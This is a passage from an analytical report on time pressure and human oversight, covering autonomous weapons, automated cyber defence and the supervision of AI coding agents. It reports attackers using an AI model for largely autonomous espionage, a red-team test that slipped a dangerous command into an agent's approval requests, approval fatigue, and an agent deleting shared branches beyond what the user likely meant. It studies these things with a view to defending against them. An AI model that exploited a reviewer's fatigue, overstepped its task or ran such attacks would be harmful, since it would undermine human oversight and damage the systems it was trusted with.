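The third premise is true of some defensive weapons. A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile skimming 5 metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds; at 900 metres a second, it arrives in about 30. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies use as a last defence, covers roughly the final two kilometres, which the missile crosses in two to seven seconds. A rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank from 100 metres away can arrive in a third of a second.

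No crew can approve each shot at that speed, but people can decide beforehand when to switch the weapon on and which directions it may cover. An incoming missile also looks very different from most other things. Waiting can be fatal. The American frigate *Stark* had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, does a similar job with more time to respond and many more friendly aircraft in view. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

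The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The system also got no reply to its radio signal requesting identification. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and their battery had no working link to the wider picture of the air battle. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

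A person was formally in the loop and had time to think, but the crew had neither information that would have made them doubt the machine nor training in when to doubt it.

In the second case, by Scharre's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, apparently to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so the order gave it permission to fire, and it did so as soon as the launchers were ready.

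In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. This is strong evidence that fast automation was useful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period. A system that mistakes one flight in 20,000 for a threat would produce about two such errors alongside nine real attacks. A Patriot crew therefore has more reason to doubt an alarm than it might expect from the system's low error rate.

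### Deciding faster and approving faster

Some users of newer targeting software have reportedly spent less time on each target than the Patriot crew had. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man, and one called himself "a stamp of approval". They did so even though a sample had shown the program to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

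The Israeli military denied this. It said the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and analysts had to examine every target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. If their figures are right, checking the whole list would have taken about 206 hours of human attention, and around 3,700 of the people on it were there by mistake.

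Officers spent only those 20 seconds on each target because they had so many to review, as in the review queues described earlier, not because the enemy was moving fast. They described pressure from above to produce more targets. Many of the targets were people at home, and an officer could have spent an hour on one of those files without losing an exchange of fire.

American figures for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence feeds and suggests targets, raise the same question. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one user could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, up from 30 without it. That cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

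Software can help a person decide faster by gathering the evidence and setting it out clearly, so that the same judgement takes less time. Review also speeds up when people approve targets without judging them, and a count of targets per hour doesn't distinguish between the two. An army could test for this by mixing known errors into the target list and checking whether reviewers still catch as many of them at the higher speed. If they catch fewer, some of the time was saved by skipping the check.

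### Delays outside the decision

The first premise also needs qualifying, because much of the time in a military operation is spent on things other than making decisions. According to CSIS, a typical drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to make the decision.

Suppose such a strike takes 40 minutes: 15 to find the target, 5 to pass on the report, 2 for the commander to decide and 18 to prepare and fly the drone. Removing the commander saves 5 per cent of the time. Halving the time for the report, preparation and flight saves 29 per cent and keeps the commander in place. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, followed the second approach. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, and developers later added tools for messaging,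 live video and keeping drones out of one another's way.

This objection weakens as automation improves. If everything else in the example shrinks to three minutes, the commander's two minutes become 40 per cent of the total, and the pressure to remove them is much greater.

Jamming may be a stronger reason than speed to let drones act without human approval. Most drones depend on a link to an operator, and when an enemy jams it, they drift off course or crash. A drone that has lost its link can't receive approval, however long it waits. CSIS reports that Russia's V2U is the closest yet to a drone that needs no link.

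### Judgement under time pressure

In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022), James Johnson, a scholar of strategy at the University of Aberdeen, returns to Boyd's ideas to argue that orientation depends on experience, intuition and a sense of what the enemy intends, and that war keeps producing situations unlike any in a machine's training data. Automating observation and action therefore does not remove the need for judgement between them. Commanders who rely on the machine may also become worse at adapting when its assessment is wrong.

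A well-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when early-warning satellites reported five American missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five. That expectation did not come from the satellite data. A programmer could have written his reasoning into the system as a rule, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

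Johnson's claim about what machines cannot do is weaker than his point about novelty. AI has kept improving at tasks that seemed to need human judgement, but neither side can fully rehearse the next war.

A related argument, made at the US Army War College, is that fast conflict worsens the decisions humans still make. In July 1988, for example, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, while his ship was also fighting small boats. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

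Supporters of automation can use the same case, since the machine was right and the people were wrong. Their main reply to these objections is that a careful side may lose. CSIS writes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But it recommends experimenting in training exercises, which would give American forces experience without removing anyone from a decision in combat. The attack on the *Stark* supports automatic defence against missiles, where L is large and the window is seconds, but it does little to justify approving a strike on a man asleep at home after a 20-second review.

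### What US policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy.

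Under the more concrete requirements, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input. Before fielding a system, the military must show that it can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need.

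The directive defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In this report's terms, the supervisory delay must be shorter than the intervention window. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle don't need the senior review if they target equipment rather than people. This exemption covers weapons such as Phalanx, for which approving each shot makes the least sense.

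A second exemption from senior review, which is harder to defend, covers weapons that find and rank targets but leave the decision to select them to an operator. The directive classes these weapons as semi-autonomous. It requires trained operators and clear displays, but sets no minimum time for the decision, so a weapon could qualify even if its operator approves a target in 20 seconds. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover targeting software as well as the drones and munitions it directs, but software that needs an operator's approval would still fall outside it, even if that approval is hurried.

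On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The department must now review the directive every year, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Days after the memorandum, a Senate committee approved a draft bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would make that standard harder to drop, but it would not make it more precise.

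### The UN talks after November 2026

An international agreement could in principle lead competing states to jointly limit what they delegate to AI. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

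A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented the mandate. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules, but the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for meaningful human control.

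Even under a binding agreement, a promise to keep human approval would influence a rival only if the rival believed it, and inspectors can't tell from a drone's exterior whether its software waits for a person. Limits on where a weapon operates, for how long and against what kinds of target might be easier to observe.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

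## Cyber attack and defence at machine speed

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone opening a file or clicking a link, so the harm grows while defenders are still working out what is happening. This differs from a missile attack, where a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond but the missile doesn't multiply in that time.

### Slammer's first ten minutes

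The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its growth from traffic reaching networks they monitored. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher.

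At that rate of doubling, one infected machine becomes about 130 after a minute and 75,000 after two minutes and 20 seconds. Slammer took longer only because its own traffic clogged the networks it spread through. Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes and would have taken ten hours to reach 75,000 machines.

Slammer's traffic alone disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle, although the worm contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything.

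Many network administrators blocked the traffic within an hour, which was fast given that they first had to identify it. This relieved the networks but came too late to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in the summer of 2002, which gave the same administrators about six months to prevent the infection.

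*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that administrators could not conceivably respond to a worm as fast as Slammer and that defences had to be automatic. It also pointed out that Slammer was unusually easy to block, because its traffic was easy to recognise and it used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used the channel that carries ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

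### How soon containment has to begin

Three of the same researchers worked on a study of how fast an automatic defence would have to be. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated worms using an equation that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases:

i'(t) = β·i(t)·(1 − i(t))

Here i is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. β (beta) is the number of new infections each infected machine causes per second while nearly all the others are still uninfected. For a worm that tries internet addresses at random, β = r × N ÷ 2³², where r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses.

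In a model of a worm like Code Red, each infected machine probes r = 10 addresses per second, and N = 360,000 machines are vulnerable. The infection rate β is then about 0.00084 per second, so an infected machine finds its next victim after about 20 minutes on average.

They compared two kinds of defence and counted either as successful if, in 95 per cent of simulations, the worm infected no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day. Blacklisting, which blocks infected machines one at a time by address, worked if it reacted to each new infection in less than 20 minutes. This is the same limit as before, because a machine cut off sooner infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out. Content filtering, which recognises the worm itself and blocks every copy at once, worked with a delay of up to two hours, because a single signature stops all further infections.

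Faster worms leave defenders much less time. If each infected machine tries 100 addresses a second, blacklisting has to react within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18, to keep the worm from infecting more than 10 per cent of machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, filtering has to begin within 2 minutes. Slammer averaged about 4,000 addresses a second. By the same reasoning, its measured doubling time implies that blacklisting would have had to cut off each infected machine within about 12 seconds. To keep infections below 1 per cent, filtering would have had to start within about 80 seconds of the first infection.

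These figures assume that every network applies the block immediately. In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 largest networks filtered traffic, covering about 99 per cent of routes between vulnerable machines. A worm trying 100 addresses a second still infected at least 18 per cent of the machines through the remaining routes, even when the defence reacted in under a second. Past a certain point, reacting faster does not reduce infections unless more networks filter traffic.

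The study covers only worms that spread more or less at random, and its exact thresholds depend on the internet of 2001. Its case for automating containment holds up better. Containment doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis, because software can recognise a worm's traffic long before anyone understands how the worm works, whereas writing and testing a repair takes people days. Knight Capital's staff could likewise have disconnected their router before they understood the fault.

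### The clocks in 2026

In most intrusions today, attackers break into one machine and then use it to reach others. The security industry calls the time between these two steps the breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells defensive software, put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, down from roughly 48 the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

Some criminals break in and then pass their access to another group, which may go on to demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The report comes from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins and sells security services. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.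 The first group also increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the 22 seconds mostly reflect work the criminals did beforehand, not how fast anyone can make a decision.

Other intruders work more slowly. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time attackers spend inside before detection, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage it was 122 days.

Defenders also face a slower race, which runs from the publication of a software flaw to its first use by attackers. This interval looks very short in Rapid7's figures, reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, and in CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026). Garrity (2026), writing for another security company, VulnCheck, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, is more sceptical. All three companies sell products or services to worried defenders.

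| Measured by | Flaws counted | Time from publication to first known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026 | Average of 3 days; 71 per cent within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36 per cent within a day |
| VulnCheck | 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 | 23 per cent on or before the day of publication; median of 80 days |

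Mandiant puts the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation at minus 7 days, because attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists.

The figures differ so much mainly because the companies count different flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) includes many old ones, and about 11 per cent had been public for more than four years before anyone saw an attack. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. But the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200 per half-year, while the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent over the previous six months. Most flaws probably don't need a response within hours, but a few do, and it is hard to identify those in time.

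### Campaigns that AI mostly runs

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its AI model Claude for espionage against about 30 organisations. A heading in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the attack as autonomous operations "with human supervision". According to AI News, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second, while people intervened at only four to six important decision points per campaign.

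Two operations a second is 7,200 an hour, so the attackers can't have approved more than a tiny fraction of them. As in cascade control, they solved their own supervision problem by making a few slow decisions and leaving the fast ones to a machine. The figures come from the company whose product the attackers misused, and outsiders can't easily check them.

A year later, Google found that Russian-speaking hackers had run what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system worked without human input and exploited flaws that already had patches (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Its makers had traded stealth for speed, so it also left traces that were easy to spot. This helps defenders, who lose most of their time in slow intrusions before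 they notice them.

These cases are still unusual. Only 8 per cent of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described AI as part of an operation, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets.

Attackers can delegate to software at less risk than defenders can, because a failed attempt usually does them little harm and they can try the next target. A mistake by a hospital's defensive software, however, may disconnect the hospital itself. Matching the attacker's speed is therefore a bad goal in itself. A defender needs to be fast only at the steps where delay lets an intruder spread.

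### An automatic response, step by step

Suppose an office laptop starts encrypting its own files at 3 a.m., as it might in a ransomware attack. A typical automated response has six steps:

1. **Alert.** Software on the laptop detects that a program is changing hundreds of files a minute.
2. **Score.** A central system combines this with other evidence, such as a login from an unusual place, to estimate how likely an attack is.
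3. **Isolate.** If the score passes a preset limit, the system cuts the laptop off from the network, except for a link to the security team.
4. **Notify.** The system sends the evidence to the analyst on call.
5. **Human review.** The analyst decides whether the attack is real and checks whether it has reached other machines.
6. **Restore.** The analyst reconnects a healthy laptop, or has an infected one wiped and rebuilt from a backup.

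In this order, a person reviews the isolation after it has happened. The company could instead notify the analyst first and wait for approval, or start a countdown during which the analyst can veto the isolation. Assume that the analyst needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and reach a judgement, that the countdown lasts 2 minutes, and that the alert sounds as soon as the intruder gets in:

| Analyst's role | Laptop isolated after | Average breakout (29 minutes) | Fastest breakout (27 seconds) |
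|---|---|---|---|
| Approves first | 20 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Watches and can veto | 2 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Reviews afterwards | 5 seconds | In time | In time |

If the alert sounds ten minutes after the break-in, approval comes too late even in the average case. The veto also gives the analyst little control. An analyst asleep for the whole countdown can't use it, so at 3 a.m. it amounts to automatic isolation with a two-minute delay. It might prevent some mistakes during working hours, if someone is at the screen.

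It makes sense for a person to approve restoring the laptop, even if nobody approved isolating it. The attack can't spread from an isolated laptop, so the user only loses working time while waiting for approval. Reconnecting it too early could restart the attack.

### What false alarms cost

The rarity of real attacks matters even more here than it did for the Patriot system. Suppose a company has 20,000 computers, and attackers break into 2 of them on a typical day. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the compromised machines and 1 per cent of the healthy ones. Each day the detector isolates about 2 compromised machines and 200 healthy ones, so fewer than one isolation in a hundred is justified.

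If an employee loses 2 hours of work to each mistake, the company loses 400 hours a day. If an analyst takes 15 minutes to review each case, the company also needs six or seven full-time analysts. A company that can't afford them ends up with the overloaded reviewers described earlier, and healthy machines stay offline for longer.

Isolating first is still worthwhile if:

p × D > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, D is the extra harm that an attack would do while the system waited for an analyst, and C is the cost of isolating a healthy machine until an analyst reconnects it. In the example, p is a little under 1 per cent, so D has to be at least 105 times C. For a laptop, that means about 210 hours of lost work. A ransomware attack that spreads through an office can easily cost more, so even this unimpressive detector may justify isolating laptops automatically. It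 wouldn't justify disconnecting the server that holds a hospital's prescriptions, where a mistake could harm patients within the hour.

The company could also set a stricter limit. Suppose the detector then flags only 0.01 per cent of healthy machines and only 75 per cent of compromised ones. False isolations fall from 200 a day to 2, and D has to be only about 1.3 times C. But the detector now misses one real break-in every two days instead of one every ten. The company might sensibly use the looser limit for laptops and the stricter one for servers.

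Attackers can exploit automatic isolation too. If they learn what sets it off, they can trigger false alarms and have the company's own defences shut down its services.

### When the defence causes the outage

The calculation also assumes that false alarms come one at a time, but a single faulty update can affect every machine that receives it. In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified an essential Windows file as a virus. Computers that quarantined the file crashed or lost their network connection.

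A far larger failure followed on 19 July 2024. At 04:09 UTC CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to help its Falcon software recognise new attack methods. Falcon runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and a fault there can crash the whole computer. The update contained such a fault, which an automatic check had missed because the check itself had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

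Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. That is roughly a hundred times as many as Slammer is known to have infected, and an average of more than 100,000 a minute until the withdrawal. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike noticed, diagnosed and withdrew the faulty update in 78 minutes, which is reasonably quick for people. But the withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet installed the update. Many of the others crashed each time they restarted, before they could receive a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were running again on 29 July, ten days after the update.

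CrowdStrike let customers delay full new versions of its software, but it released this kind of update to everyone at once because new attacks spread quickly. If it had sent the update to 1 per cent of the computers first and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The rest would have received the new protection an hour later. The company has since adopted staged releases.

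Experts said a surge in software patches was likely behind a run of outages in November 2026. AI tools have made flaws much quicker to find, so organisations have far more of them to fix. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys reported in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). One security executive said organisations install emergency patches in essential systems within hours, often without full testing.

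*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a network malfunction grounded flights for more than four hours. The evidence for hurried patching is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after patching for a recently discovered flaw. The agency said only that an internal network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

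The causes are much less clear in the other cases. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. That doesn't sound like an emergency patch, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause. JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Experts told The Straits Times that patching was probably a major factor, but some of them work for companies that sell security products.

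Even so, organisations can test most patches properly and keep the emergency procedure for the few that need it. VulnCheck's figures imply that attackers used only about 0.6 per cent of newly published flaws within a month. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, takes this approach in its guidance. It recommends patching within as little as three days when there is evidence of attacks or when a flaw is especially exposed or dangerous, as Garrity describes.

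### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

Automatic action with later human review is sound when waiting for a person would let the attack spread, when a mistake affects little and when somebody can quickly undo it. Isolating a laptop usually passes all of these tests. Other common defensive actions pass only some:

| Automatic action | If it is a mistake | Sensible role for a person |
|---|---|---|
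| Isolate one laptop | One person loses a few hours | Reviews afterwards |
| Lock one employee's account | Usually minor, but serious for a doctor on duty | Reviews afterwards, with exceptions agreed beforehand |
| Disconnect a payment system | Customers can't pay | Approves first, unless an attack is already spreading |
| Delete suspicious files | Permanent loss if no backup exists | Approves deletion after automatic quarantine |
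| Update every computer at once | Every computer may fail together | Approves each stage of a gradual release |

Replacing an irreversible action with a reversible one often removes the need to choose between speed and human judgement. A system can quarantine a suspicious file in milliseconds and give an analyst a week to decide whether to delete it. The analyst is still in control if they regularly check the quarantined files and restore the harmless ones, but is only intervening opportunistically if they wait for an employee to complain.

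A fast defence helps much less against an intruder who stays hidden for 122 days. Detectors set strictly enough to act without approval tend to miss someone who behaves like an ordinary employee, and loosening them would isolate many ordinary employees. An analyst who spends an afternoon each week reviewing old login records would be slow on any of the timescales above, but could still find such an intruder months earlier.

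## Supervising AI agents by approval, interruption and later review

A person can supervise an AI agent by approving each action before it happens, by watching the agent and interrupting it, or by reviewing its actions afterward. The analyst who reads old login records uses only the last of these methods. Most of the evidence on all three comes from coding agents, which write, run and repair software, and much of it comes from a company that sells such an agent.

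### What happens between two human messages

An agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the cycle in which the model and the program work. The model reads the task and the record so far and chooses a step, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the longer record and chooses again. The cycle repeats until the model judges the task finished or asks a question, or until somebody stops the agent.

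Step times vary a lot, since reading a file takes moments and running a large set of tests can take many minutes. The espionage agents described earlier peaked at several steps a second. The best data on ordinary use are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn was about 45 seconds. One turn in a thousand lasted more than roughly 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

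If a step takes five seconds, a median turn contains 9 steps and a 45-minute turn contains 540. Anthropic found that the number of actions Claude took in a row when its own staff used it rose from 9.8 to 21.2 during 2025. These figures are probably out of date. Some customers were leaving agents to work overnight by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

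### Approving each action

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, which is in theory the strongest form of control. In practice, users accepted 93 per cent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97 per cent.

Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If 97 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent of all commands. A better measure is how often reviewers approve unsafe commands, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on coding tasks in a test environment, a research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or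 more earlier requests.

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The decline was proportionally much larger than on Mackworth's clock. Claude Code users also get plenty of exposure, since Anthropic reports that they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Anthropic had an interest in the experiment's result, which it published to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, and people may well look harder when their own database is at stake. But even if they rejected three times as many such commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

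Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code submits for approval. Plans are infrequent, usually come just after the user has thought about the task, and describe the whole job in ordinary language. People are evidently reading them, but some rejections only express a different preference, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

A permission request shows a single command and often leaves out what the user would need to judge it. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To refuse that command for the right reason, a person has to notice where the branches are, which takes longer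 than pressing a key.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point either bypassed Claude Code's approval requests altogether or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests bypassed. On 14 August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

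### Watching and interrupting

People who stop approving each action can still monitor the agent. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight and that the interruptions indicate "some form of active monitoring".

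That is plausible, but there are other explanations. New users who refuse a command when asked don't need to interrupt it later, so some of the increase may be corrections that users would earlier have made by refusing. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Finally, the comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

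Users interrupt agents partly to correct errors, but also for other reasons. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user had received enough help (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). If the 32 per cent figure also holds for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3 turns out of 100. This category doesn't distinguish between stopping a harmful deletion and explaining which version of a program to use.

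Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses give the supervisor time to think, much as the better airline crews made time by delaying their approach. This only works if the agent recognises when it is unsure, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

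The number of interruptions isn't enough to answer the question. Suppose two users each watch 100 turns, ten of which contain a dangerous action. Five of the dangerous actions produce a visible error message and five don't.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 9 | 9 |
| Visible dangers stopped in time | 4 | 5 |
| Quiet dangers stopped in time | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless turns interrupted | 1 | 4 |
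| Dangers missed | 2 | 5 |

Two users can both interrupt 9 per cent of turns while one is monitoring skilfully and the other is reacting to whatever stands out. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what each user missed, which a log of interruptions doesn't record. The researcher could find out by planting known errors, some obvious and some subtle. It would also help to know whether each interruption came before the action took effect, and whether people interrupt more often when an action is hard to reverse.

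Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi suggest two further signs in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. One is whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other is whether people disagree with the agent less as its work gets more complex. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that collecting such data is a form of workplace surveillance and that any measure can lose its value once it becomes a target, as when staff open a log only because the company counts how often they do.

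In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate a turn of 540 steps would include about four, which the person watching would have to find among the rest.

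### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem goes beyond approval fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking the agent's steps and foreseeing consequences. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than users can review them, so they rely on shortcuts. In studies, developers have assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

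Meanwhile, the out-of-the-loop problem sets in, and the user also loses skill by doing less of the underlying work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this loss of skill an irony of automation, because it leaves operators least prepared for the cases the machine can't handle. Mitchell and her colleagues add that companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents, so approvals from tired users may reward output that is easy to skim and sounds confident. Later agents would then be harder to supervise, even if no developer intended it.

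The experiment with the paid testers supports the first part of this argument, and the driving and process-control studies described earlier support the claim about lost awareness. The evidence that using agents erodes skill over months is weaker, because it relies heavily on self-reports and on studies of other tasks, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with AI. The training loop is a reasonable warning, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* doesn't document a case of it.

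One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to have authorised. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The best evidence that people will adapt is Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more, which suggests that they learn where to look.

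Both sides may be right, because they describe different timescales. The testers' attention fell within a single session, while Anthropic's users changed their habits over hundreds of sessions. Someone can know which commands are dangerous and still miss one late in a long session. People also learn from experience only when they find out about mistakes. Programmers have an advantage because faulty code often fails a test. In law, medicine or finance, as Anthropic notes, checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort, so people may be slower to learn where to look.

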